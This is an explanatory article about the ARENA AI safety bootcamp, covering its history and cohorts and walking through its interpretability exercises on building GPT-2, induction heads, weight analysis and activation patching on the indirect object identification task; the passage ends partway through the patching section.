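# The ARENA Bootcamp's Interpretability Curriculum and Its Role as a Route into Research

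## What ARENA is and where its course came from

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a bootcamp in London that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. It runs full time for five weeks, or four for those who skip the optional first week. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Participants spend most of their time writing code. They build a small language model and examine its internal workings, train agents by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), write tests of what models can do, and finish with a capstone project they choose themselves. ARENA publishes the exercises online for free, so people can also work through them without attending.

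One week of the course covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour. Researchers in this field examine a network's weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes for each input.

In its 2023 call for its second cohort, ARENA promised to prepare people for careers as research engineers, whether at leading organisations or as independent researchers. In its 2026 call for its ninth, it described its purpose slightly differently, as giving participants the engineering skills, community and confidence to contribute directly to technical AI safety. Independent research also takes research judgment, often called research taste, which is the ability to choose good problems and experiments, doubt one's own results and know when to change course. An exercise usually supplies the problem, the experiment and the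 expected result, so it is unclear how much judgment a course built from exercises can teach.

Some of that teaching may happen later, in a mentored fellowship, where a participant spends weeks or months doing research under an experienced researcher. MATS, the most prominent of ARENA's onward routes, runs for 12 weeks; LASR Labs and Pivotal are two others. *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's 2023 report on the second cohort, similarly defines a research fellowship as working in depth with a mentor at an institution on one specific safety project, as opposed to building skills or working alone. O'Rourke and McDougall also hoped that people would go from ARENA into such programmes and develop there as independent researchers, so from early on the organisers expected part of a researcher's training to happen elsewhere.

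### Whom ARENA admits and how the days run

Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an online interview. They need good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. According to ARENA's 2026 report on its eighth cohort, the two main selection criteria are technical aptitude and how likely the person is to go into safety work rather than general AI development. ARENA uses the second criterion because both kinds of work require the same skills. When the report on the second cohort came out, one reader commented that ARENA seemed to have trained "a cohort of potential capabilities researchers", meaning people who would make AI more powerful. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, replied that the organisers had selected strongly for prior familiarity with alignment.

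ARENA does not admit complete beginners and says it is not an entry-level programme. Of the 26 people who finished the eighth cohort, twelve held or were working towards a doctorate, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Earlier cohorts drew more heavily on software engineers. According to ARENA's report on the fourth cohort, ten of its 33 participants had more than four years' experience in software engineering. People with such backgrounds might well have gone into research without a bootcamp, which makes it harder to tell what the bootcamp did for them.

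ARENA pays for travel, housing and meals but offers no stipend. Since the third cohort it has been based at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that also houses several safety organisations and fellowships.

A typical day starts with a lecture on the ideas behind the exercises. Participants then work through the exercises in pairs, a practice called pair programming. There is usually some short reading too. When a pair gets stuck, they call a teaching assistant through a "summon TA" function in Slack. At the end of the day everyone fills in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers about partners to pair them with the people they work best with. Guest researchers give talks at least twice a week.

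Participants get less guidance as the weeks go on. In the interpretability week, those who finish the core exercises choose from many others. They have the most freedom to choose a problem in the final five days, when they replicate a research paper, extend one, or pursue a project of their own. Teaching assistants remain available, but ARENA says these parts are meant to help participants develop their own research and implementation skills.

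### What a transformer computes

The models in the interpretability exercises are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots. A transformer language model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the", every word is one token, so the row has five positions. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that participants build themselves, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and predicts which of them comes next.

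First the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes its position in the row. In the smallest version of GPT-2 these vectors have 768 entries. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer does this to the vector at every position:

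new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Layers only add to the stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask how much any one component added. Much interpretability work depends on this.

At the last position in the example, the stream begins with only the word "the" and its place in the row. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head at the last position computes a score for every position up to and including its own, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. One head might put most of its weight on "sat", and another on "cat". The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all, and training, not a programmer, determines what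 information each one picks out.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix and gets one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the model's probability for that token is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only differences between logits matter. If "mat" has a logit 2 higher than "moon", the model considers "mat" about 7.4 times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4).

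### Where the material came from

McDougall had also attended a bootcamp, the second run (MLAB2) of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had created. In a comment under the report on the second ARENA cohort, McDougall recalls quitting a job after MLAB2 to work on alignment full time, despite not yet being ready to apply for full-time posts. In the same comment, McDougall attributes much of the value of such programmes to contacts, motivation and a sense of community, and not only to skills.

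O'Rourke and McDougall say the curriculum was modelled on MLAB and on an open deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton. Feedback from ARENA's first cohort also shaped it. The heavy emphasis on exercises came from MLAB and reflects the view that people should be able to use a technique, not just have read about it. Much of the first week also came from MLAB. Someone who had already taken WMLB, a version of MLAB for university groups, asked where to join the second cohort and was told that the first weeks of the two courses matched quite closely. ARENA had added PyTorch Lightning (a library that shortens training code) and some working habits such as type-checking, debugging and using GPT as a coding aid.

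ARENA's course diverged from WMLB's in interpretability. The same applicant remarked that WMLB's material on the subject "wasn't very polished" and left out two topics that ARENA covered, superposition and indirect object identification. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Indirect object identification is a much-studied task in which a model has to work out which of two people a sentence should name next. ARENA based its interpretability exercises largely on open-source tutorials by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. The second cohort's chapter began with building a transformer from scratch and went on to a sample of published research, much of it through Nanda's material.

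McDougall later wrote a large part of the interpretability course. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes how the exercises on indirect object identification, superposition and function vectors (activations that carry a task from one prompt to another) were developed, starting with replicating a paper. McDougall also does this research professionally, having worked for about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team before moving to Google DeepMind, according to McDougall's own profile on the Effective Altruism Forum.

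More people have worked on the course since 2024. McDougall taught throughout the third cohort, and a rotating group of teaching assistants took over the teaching for the fourth. Chloe Li led the programme for that cohort and designed curriculum with James Hindmarch. By the eighth cohort, Hindmarch led the programme and had written new exercises on AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it is untrustworthy). David Quarel, the head teaching assistant, had written new reinforcement learning material, and McDougall had written a chapter on alignment science.

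### Eight cohorts and a shorter interpretability course

McDougall counted five full-time participants in the first cohort. Rushing dates the work in *ARENA-work*, a public folder of exercises from the "2022 Virtual ARENA program", to October through December 2022, which agrees with McDougall's remark in 2023 that the first iteration was about a year old. The organisers expected 15 to 25 people in the second cohort, and 16 answered the exit survey. The fourth cohort was three times the size of the third, and numbers have stayed close to 30 since, according to ARENA's reports on ARENA 5.0, ARENA 6.0 and ARENA 7.0. The dates for the third and fifth cohorts are the planned ones from ARENA's calls for applicants.

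| Cohort | Dates | Participants | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | October–December 2022 | 5 full-time | Included reinforcement learning |
| 2.0 | 22 May–30 June 2023 | At least 16 | Fundamentals (5 days), transformers and interpretability (8), reinforcement learning (7), training at scale (4), capstone |
| 3.0 | 8 January–2 February 2024 (planned) | 11 | Fundamentals, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, paper replication (5 days each) |
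| 4.0 | 2 September–4 October 2024 | 33 | New week on evaluating language models; capstones return |
| 5.0 | 28 April–30 May 2025 | 28 | Capstone week doubles as a careers week |
| 6.0 | 1 September–3 October 2025 | 27 | Capstone and careers week again |
| 7.0 | 5 January–6 February 2026 | 29 | Broadly the same structure as 8.0 |
| 8.0 | 25 May–26 June 2026 | 27 began, 26 finished | One week each on fundamentals, interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations and capstones |

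ARENA announced a ninth cohort of about 30 people for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with broadly the same structure as the eighth.

ARENA spent eight days on transformers and interpretability in 2023 and has spent one working week on them since. The first cut came from shortening the whole programme from six weeks to four. Excluding final projects, these topics took up one-third of the taught days in both the second cohort (8 of 24) and the third (5 of 15). Their share fell to a quarter only in the fourth cohort, when ARENA added a week on evaluations.

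O'Rourke and McDougall already wanted a better balance in 2023. They thought interpretability suited newcomers because it gives quick feedback, doesn't need much prior knowledge or computing power, and has plenty of open problems. But they also thought it was popular with new researchers partly because there was so much teaching material, including ARENA's. On that view, good exercises steer people towards a field as well as training them for it, and ARENA was in a good position to write equally thorough ones for other kinds of safety research. This is unusually frank for course organisers discussing their most popular chapter. It also bears on research judgment, since good tutorials are a rather weak reason to choose a problem.

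The plan was to teach techniques that use a model's internals without trying to explain them, such as steering its output by changing activations. It was also to give more room to different research agendas, including adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check). The techniques were added to the third cohort's interpretability chapter. The organisers delayed new chapters on adversarial attacks, evaluations and oversight, partly because they wanted to work with experts in those areas and partly because they worried that good public teaching material could also help people make AI more capable.

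Meanwhile the interpretability material kept growing. The third cohort's chapter was much more extensive than the second's but was given three fewer days, and ARENA told applicants that most people would have time for only a few of its optional exercise sets. Time was still short in 2026, when some participants in the eighth cohort reported that they and others had got through only about half of the week's material. One asked whether the course should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability, given where the industry was heading.

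Only part of the week goes to interpretability. In the second cohort's plan, the first two days of the chapter covered building, training and sampling from transformers. If the current week is split similarly, participants get three or four days of interpretability practice before the course moves on to reinforcement learning. Those who choose an interpretability project also get the capstone week.

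## Building a transformer and finding induction heads

ARENA's interpretability chapter opens with two exercise sets that prepare students for most of the others. In set 1.1, students write GPT-2 in code. In set 1.2, they study a much smaller transformer to work out how it continues a sequence that has already appeared once in its input. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, counted twelve sets in the chapter. Kaieda also found a note in ARENA's code repository that described all but these two as optional, but wasn't sure the note was up to date. BlueDot's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a unit in an online course that uses ARENA's exercises, makes the same division. ARENA's announcement of eight later sets, *New ARENA material*, recommends 1.1 as a prerequisite for all of them and 1.2 as useful groundwork for some.

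### Writing GPT-2 piece by piece

According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Build a transformer*, part of an independent study guide to the exercises, ARENA based set 1.1 on a video walkthrough by Neel Nanda. Students first look at what goes into a transformer (tokens) and what comes out (logits). They then write each part of the smallest GPT-2 as a separate module, a block of code with its own weights:

- The embedding looks up each token's 768 numbers in a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. A second table has a row for each of 1,024 positions.
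- Layer norm rescales the vector at one position before a layer reads it. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Before that last step, a vector with just the two entries 1 and 3 would become −1 and 1.
- Attention is the most intricate part, and its formula comes after this list.
- The MLP expands the 768 numbers at a position to 3,072, passes each through a curved function that shrinks most negative values towards zero, and compresses the result back to 768.
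- The unembedding is the final matrix, which produces the logits.

For attention, let X be a matrix with one row for each position, holding the residual stream there after layer norm. Leaving out some constant terms, each head has four weight matrices of its own and computes

Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

output = AVW_O

The rows of Q, K and V are called queries, keys and values. The head calculates how strongly position i should read from position j by taking the dot product of query i and key j and dividing it by √d, where d is the length of a query (64 in GPT-2, so the divisor is 8). The causal mask, M, adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, so information can only move forwards through the text. Softmax then turns each row of scores into attention weights, just as it turns logits into probabilities.

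In the previous section's example, "The cat sat on the", suppose the query at the last position has a dot product of 40 with the key at "sat" and 0 with the other four keys. Dividing by 8 gives one score of 5 and four of 0. The exponentials are 148.4 and four 1s, so "sat" gets a weight of 148.4/152.4, or about 0.97. The queries and keys determine where the head reads from, while V and W_O determine what it then adds to the stream.

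Each module comes with checks. *Building GPT-2 From Scratch*, an independent build that uses Nanda's demonstration code, shows how they work. The first check runs random numbers through the module and prints the shape of the output. For layer norm, an input of two sequences, each with four positions of 768 numbers, should produce an output of the same shape. The second check loads GPT-2's real weights into the student's module, runs it on an activation recorded from the real GPT-2, and counts how many output values match the original's to within about 0.1%. For a correct layer norm, all of them match. The finished model should predict the same next tokens as GPT-2, which continues "I live in France, and I speak" with "French".

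The second check is far stricter than the first because it catches mistakes that leave the output's shape unchanged, such as forgetting to divide by 8 or masking the earlier positions instead of the later ones. Each part has its own check, so students find an error in the module that contains it rather than when the full twelve-layer model produces bad English. This makes debugging much easier than in research, where nobody has a finished answer to compare against.

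Bookkeeping often slows students down. Kaieda mostly got stuck on tracking the axes of multi-dimensional arrays, not on the mathematics. arena-in-12-weeks suggests keeping a written table of shapes. For two prompts of six tokens, every stage has shape 2 × 6 × 768 until the unembedding widens the last axis to 50,257, so a different shape anywhere else indicates a bug. The guide treats the remaining parts of the set, which cover training the model and sampling text from it, as extra work, and warns that students probably won't finish in one sitting.

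### Reading and changing activations with TransformerLens

For set 1.2, students switch from their own code to TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and changing a model's activations. Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, out of frustration with the tools available outside the company. As arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box* explains, an ordinary run of a model discards its intermediate results. TransformerLens gives each of them a name and a hook, a point where the user can attach a function. Simplified, the basic operations look like this:

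```
model  = load_model("gpt2-small")
tokens = model.to_tokens("The cat sat on the mat")

# Run the model and keep every activation
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
pattern = cache["pattern", layer 0]    # 12 heads x 7 positions x 7 positions

# Run it again, changing one activation on the way
def remove_head_8(values, hook):
    values[head 8] = 0
    return values

model.run_with_hooks(tokens, at "layer 0 values" call remove_head_8)
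```

The cache works like a dictionary. Here the student looks up the first layer's attention weights and gets a 7 × 7 grid for each of the 12 heads. Each row shows how much one position attends to the positions in the columns. The grid is 7 × 7 because TransformerLens adds a start marker before the six-token prompt. The weights in each row must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy usually puts them on the first token, where they are harmless. The marker also shifts every position by one, which causes many bugs.

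The second half of the pseudocode sets one head's values to zero, which is called ablating the head. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* does this to head 8 in GPT-2's first layer, and the loss on one sentence rises from 4.00 to 5.45. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A rise of 1.45 means the correct tokens became about 4.3 times less likely on (geometric) average. So the head matters for that sentence, but the rise in loss isn't enough to tell what the head does. A hook can also insert an activation from a different run, which is the basis of activation patching.

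### The same random tokens, twice

Most of set 1.2 concerns a toy transformer with two layers of 12 attention heads and no MLPs or layer norm. Having so few parts makes the heads easier to study. Information about position enters the model's queries and keys but not its values, which also makes induction heads form two to three times earlier in training, according to arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*.

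Students feed the model a block of random tokens followed by the same block again. The blocks are typically 50 tokens long, but four are enough to show the idea:

start, lamp, seven, frog, blue, lamp, seven, frog, blue

Because the tokens are random, the model can't have memorised the phrase and can't predict it from which words usually go together. At the first "lamp", nothing indicates that "seven" comes next. A model that gave about 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of ln(50,000), or 10.8. At the second "lamp", the pair "lamp, seven" is already in the prompt. If the model uses it and gives "seven" a probability of 0.8, the loss there is −ln(0.8), or 0.22. The student can score eight predictions in this example. The first five have a loss of around 10.8 (including the one at the first "blue", since nothing yet shows that the block will repeat), and the last three have a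 loss of around 0.22.

These numbers are made up, but real models follow the same pattern. In the TransformerLens demo, GPT-2's loss on 50 random tokens repeated twice falls sharply at the halfway point.

The fall shows that the model uses the first copy to predict the second. It doesn't show how. arena-in-12-weeks asks students to keep these apart, as an observation and a hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the model contains an induction head, a head that attends to whatever followed the current token last time and makes that token more likely. This predicts exactly where the head should put its attention. In a block of N tokens, the right place is N − 1 positions back, which here is three. The start marker is position 0, and the attention weights in the table are again invented:

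| Position | Token | Earlier copy | Where an induction head attends | Attention weight there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | 1 | 2 (seven) | 0.90 |
| 6 | seven | 2 | 3 (frog) | 0.80 |
| 7 | frog | 3 | 4 (blue) | 0.85 |
| 8 | blue | 4 | 5 (lamp) | 0.65 |

The head's induction score is the average of those weights:

(0.90 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.65) / 4 = 0.80

On a plot of the attention grid, these cells form a diagonal stripe. A head that always attended to the previous token would score close to 0, because its stripe would be on a different diagonal. A head that spread its attention evenly over every available position would score 0.14 in this example, but only about 0.014 with blocks of 50 tokens. Longer blocks are therefore better than blocks of four, because they make it less likely that a head gets a noticeable score without doing induction.

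ARENA's code averages the whole diagonal, which includes two cells from the first copy. According to arena-in-12-weeks, this usually lowers the score by a few percent with 50-token blocks and leaves the ranking of heads unchanged. In the toy model, heads 1.4 and 1.10 (heads 4 and 10 in the second layer, counting from zero) usually score high. Head 0.7, in the first layer, mostly attends to the previous token. The guide suggests repeating the search with new blocks and other lengths, then scrambling the second copy to see whether the pattern weakens as it should.

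Researchers still use this test in much the same form. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies it to SpiritLM, a model that handles speech and text, with sequences of 50 random tokens that appear four times in a row. The paper excludes the most and least frequent 4% of the vocabulary and averages each head's attention over the last three copies.

### What the score can miss

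A high induction score shows where a head attends on one artificial kind of input. Head 1.4 can look like an induction head on repeated tokens but, on ordinary prose, attend mostly to the first token. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads do more than the simple definition suggests. When a token has appeared several times with different successors, these heads use the tokens before it to pick out the predictive successor. A repeated block with no internal duplicates can't reveal this, because each token has only one earlier match.

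A low score can mislead too. One experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) penalised a model during training for attending in the induction pattern. The stripe disappeared, but the model still learned to continue repeated random sequences, by reading the information it needed from positions one step away. A student who looked only for the stripe would have concluded that the model had no copying mechanism.

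Even when the stripe is present, it doesn't show what the head adds to the prediction. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, another independent guide to the set, treats attention patterns as clues and looks for stronger evidence elsewhere. One source is ablation, in which the student measures the loss on the second copy three times: with the model intact, with the suspected induction head set to zero, and with a low-scoring head set to zero for comparison. Zeroing the suspected head should raise the loss much more. As arena-in-12-weeks notes, setting a head to zero is a blunt method, because the rest of the model may never normally receive an all-zero activation from it. Some of the rise in loss may come from this unusual input.

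The other method is direct logit attribution, which works because every layer only adds to the residual stream. Apart from constant terms, each logit in the toy model is a sum of 25 contributions, one directly from the embedding and one from each of the 24 heads. At the second "lamp", the student can calculate exactly how much head 1.4 adds to the logit for "seven". The method measures only a head's direct effect. A first-layer head may add almost nothing to the right logit and still be essential because a second-layer head depends on it, as happens in induction.

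### How two heads work together

The mechanism needs a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. At the second "lamp" in the example, it goes like this:

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head at position 2 ("seven") attends to position 1 and adds a vector to the stream that amounts to "the token before this one was lamp". It does the same at every other position, with whatever token came before.
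2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from its own token, "lamp". It forms its keys from the vectors that the first layer added. The best match for "lamp" is therefore the key at position 2.
3. The induction head copies information about "seven" from position 2, which raises the logit for "seven".

In the first step, the previous-token head moves the match forward by one position. Without it, a head that searched for "lamp" would find the first "lamp" and copy that instead of the token after it.

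Set 1.2 retraces much of the analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021). The exercises draw on Nanda's tutorials, so they come fairly directly from one of the researchers. The paper covers transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Induction heads developed only in the two-layer models, because an induction head relies on another head's output, and heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output.

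A one-layer model can still copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues describe such models as collections of "skip-trigrams". Each skip-trigram raises the probability of a next token based on the current token and one earlier token. After "keep", for example, a head might make "mind" more likely when the current token is "in", and "bay" more likely when it is "at". But a head computes where to attend separately from how the attended token affects the output, so a single head that learns both phrases also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The researchers often found errors of this kind.

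Random tokens make a good test of the theory because an induction head doesn't depend on which words usually go together. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later gave a stricter definition, which requires a head to find the earlier match on repeated random tokens and also to copy, meaning that it raises the logit of the token it attends to. The score from the four-token example tests only the matching.

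### Finding the mechanism in the weights

Everything up to this point depends on running the model on particular inputs. In the last part of set 1.2, students look for the same mechanism in the weights, which don't change with the input. arena-in-12-weeks calls this part demanding and advises students to leave it until they are comfortable with caching and hooks.

The first step is to multiply a head's four matrices together in pairs:

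W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

W_OV = W_V W_O

The query-key matrix, W_QK, takes the vectors at two positions and gives the raw score for attending from one to the other. The output-value matrix, W_OV, takes the vector at the position a head attends to and gives what the head adds to the stream. Both are 768 × 768 in the toy model. In an induction head, W_QK handles matching and W_OV handles copying, and students can examine each separately.

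To check whether the head copies tokens, the student multiplies W_OV by the embedding W_E on the left and the unembedding W_U on the right. The product W_E W_OV W_U has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in the row for "seven" and the column for "frog" is the effect of attending to "seven" on the logit for "frog". If the head copies, the largest numbers should be on the diagonal, where each token raises its own logit. With about 50,000 tokens, the matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so TransformerLens stores it as the product of two thin matrices rather than in full.

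That many entries need a summary. Elhage and colleagues used the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches the directions that it doesn't turn. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues, the TransformerLens demo computes a copying score of

Σλᵢ / Σ|λᵢ|

using the real part where the numbers are complex. Eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 would give 4/6, or 0.67, and a score of 1 means that they are all positive. Elhage and colleagues considered this strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens that it should be copying.

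The matching has a similar check, except that the induction head's keys have to pass through the previous-token head first. The student multiplies

W_E · W_QK (induction head) · (W_E · W_OV (previous-token head))ᵀ

and again looks for a strong diagonal. It means that the head attends most to positions where the preceding token is the same as the current one.

All this assumes that the student already knows which two heads form the pair. The composition score is a way to find out. It measures how far one head reads from the directions in the residual stream that an earlier head writes to. A later head can use an earlier one's output in its queries, its keys or its values, and induction uses the keys. The score for keys is

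‖W_OV (earlier) · W_QKᵀ (later)‖ / (‖W_OV (earlier)‖ × ‖W_QK (later)‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. In a stream with just two dimensions, suppose the earlier head writes only to the first. If the later head's keys also read only from the first, the score is 1. If they read only from the second, the product is zero and so is the score. Real heads fall in between, and even unrelated random matrices overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shape would get. For the toy model, with 12 heads in each layer, there are 144 pairs of heads and 432 scores across the three kinds of composition.

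In the original paper, this analysis found significant composition only through keys, and only with one head in the first layer, the previous-token head. This result was partly wrong because of a bug the researchers later found in their software, which used a shortcut for matrix products that is valid for eigenvalues but not for this norm. The faulty formula happened to respond strongly to the composition that induction requires and filtered out the rest. The corrected figure still shows the link to the previous-token head, along with others missing from the first version. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

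The correction may be as useful as the original result to anyone learning to do research. The faulty figure agreed with the theory and was tidier than the correct one, so there was little reason to suspect it. A student whose code reproduces the expected picture has similarly little reason to suspect an error, although the exercise, unlike the research, has a known answer.

### Which decisions the student makes

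Students write a lot of code in these two sets, but ARENA has already made most of the research decisions:

| Stage | What ARENA has decided | What is left to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Building GPT-2 | The parts, their order and what counts as correct | The code inside each part |
| Testing for repetition | The model, the random input and the comparison of losses | The code, and saying what the fall in loss does and doesn't show |
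| Finding the heads | The hypothesis and the attention pattern to look for | Turning the pattern into a score, reading the plots and choosing extra checks |
| Removing heads | The method and where in the model to apply it | Comparing the results and judging whether an effect is large |
| Analysing the weights | Which matrices to multiply and the composition formula | Writing the calculation and interpreting the results |

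The right-hand column involves some judgment. A student who scrambles the second copy of the block to see whether the stripe weakens is trying to prove a result wrong, which is a useful research habit. But the exercise also works for someone who skips this check, because the heads they are looking for are really there.

Elhage and colleagues had to make the decisions in the middle column themselves. They left out MLPs because they had made little progress understanding them. They considered totally random repeated tokens probably the hardest test of their theory. They also asked whether one of their checks was circular, because they had picked out the induction heads by their high composition scores and then partly used the same matrices to confirm what the heads did. They answered that a high score gave no reason to expect mostly positive eigenvalues, so the check could have failed. Students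 can follow this reasoning in the paper, but the exercise doesn't require them to come up with it.

Other resources teach the same material with less guidance. The Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic published the paper, has a companion problem set in which readers set the individual weights of attention heads by hand to carry out a given algorithm. ARENA's students instead find a mechanism that training has produced. Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, on which ARENA is partly modelled, also has an interpretability exercise. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* describes one learner's work on it, which took about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material. The learner found that material helpful partly because it came with so many ready-made functions.

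While working through ARENA with an AI coding assistant, Kaieda began running experiments that the exercises didn't ask for, and has announced articles about two of them. One is about a GPT-2 that keeps working after an attention head is removed, and the other is about two methods of measuring a head's importance that gave opposite answers. Both experiments start from techniques in set 1.2, but Kaieda had to notice that the results were odd and decide to pursue them.

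## Tracing a circuit by patching activations

ARENA's set 1.4.1 moves from two cooperating heads to a behaviour that involves 26. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which attention heads perform the task and how they work together. They did the research at Redwood Research, which created the MLAB bootcamp.

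McDougall based the set on Nanda's notebook *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, from TransformerLens, and took the remaining material from the paper. Nanda uses quick methods in the notebook to find the outline of the circuit, and acknowledges that they sacrifice rigour. *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, an unofficial study guide, divides the set into five main parts: setting up the task, logit attribution, activation patching, path patching and a replication of the full circuit. It treats the last two as extra work, so its readers may never reach the paper's more careful methods.

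### The logit difference

The student first needs a number for how well the model does the task. The logit difference is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

On one prompt in the notebook, GPT-2 gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35. The difference is 2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely as "John". The metric deliberately compares only these two names, so it ignores "the", which has a slightly higher logit than "John" at 15.38. To finish the sentence, the model must also predict a person, and a name rather than "them" or "her", but anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out of the difference.

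The notebook uses eight prompts in four pairs. The prompts in a pair are identical except for who gives the object, so a general preference for one name cancels out in the average. GPT-2 has such a preference, because a constant term in its final layer favours "John" over "Mary" by 1 logit. The average logit difference is 3.55. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the task is 79.7%. This figure is probably lower because the correct name has to beat every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

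### Splitting the difference among the heads

Direct logit attribution, which students applied to single logits in set 1.2, can also split the logit difference among the model's components. Leaving out constant terms, a component's contribution is

(o / s) · (u_Mary − u_John)

where o is the vector that the component adds at the last position, u_Mary and u_John are the two names' columns in the unembedding matrix, and s is the factor by which the final layer norm divides the stream. The value of s depends on the whole stream, so the student holds it at whatever it was in that run. The contributions then add up to the logit difference, and the notebook checks that they do.

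Very few heads matter. Head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) contributes 2.99 of the 3.55, and 9.6 also contributes a lot. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 push strongly towards the wrong name. The MLPs add very little. If the student applies the same calculation to the stream after each layer, the difference stays near zero until layer 7, and nearly all of it appears in layer 9.

As in set 1.2, the method misses heads that affect the output only through later heads. Here, the missed heads are the ones that detect which name has appeared twice.

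### Swapping one activation

Activation patching can find them. The student needs two prompts that differ in one respect:

- Clean: When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
- Corrupted: When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to

The correct answer to the first is "Mary" and to the second "John". The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache every activation.
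2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still counting "Mary" as the correct name.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but use a hook to overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference and convert it into a score:

   score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

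5. Repeat for the next activation.

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. In the notebook, the average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. The two mirror each other because each corrupted prompt is also the other clean prompt in its pair, with the answers reversed. Suppose the student patches the residual stream at one layer and position, and the logit difference rises from −3.55 to 1.42 (an invented figure). The score is

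(1.42 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 4.97 / 7.10 = 0.70

Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patch that lowered the logit difference to −4.26 would score −0.10, because the model would favor the wrong name even more strongly.

Students start by patching the residual stream, one layer and position at a time. With 12 layers and prompts of 15 tokens, this takes 180 runs and produces a grid of scores. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the second mention of a name, so patching that position turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one and has to score 1. The high scores stay at that position through the early layers, then move to the last position at around layers 7 and 8. Almost all other scores are close to 0. The model apparently processes the repeated name where it occurs, then moves the result to where it makes its prediction.

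Students then patch each of the 144 heads individually. Three early heads (3.0, 5.5 and 6.9) and three middle ones (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) now stand out, along with late heads that logit attribution had already found. Students can also patch only where a head attends, or only the values it reads. The values matter for the middle heads, while attention matters for the early and late ones. Nanda interprets this to mean that early heads detect the repeated name and middle heads carry that information to the last position, where it determines which name the late heads attend to.

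The first MLP layer also scores highly, but Nanda thinks this is misleading. That layer seems to work as an extension of the embedding in GPT-2 Small, so it matters for almost any task.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The notebook inserts clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising inserts corrupted activations into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), which refers newcomers to ARENA's exercises for an introduction, warns that the two methods are not symmetric. Denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising shows which are necessary to maintain it.

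They illustrate this with a component C that reads from two others, A and B:

| Experiment | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone in a corrupted run | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Restores the behaviour |
| Corrupt A alone in a clean run | Breaks the behaviour | No effect, because B still works |

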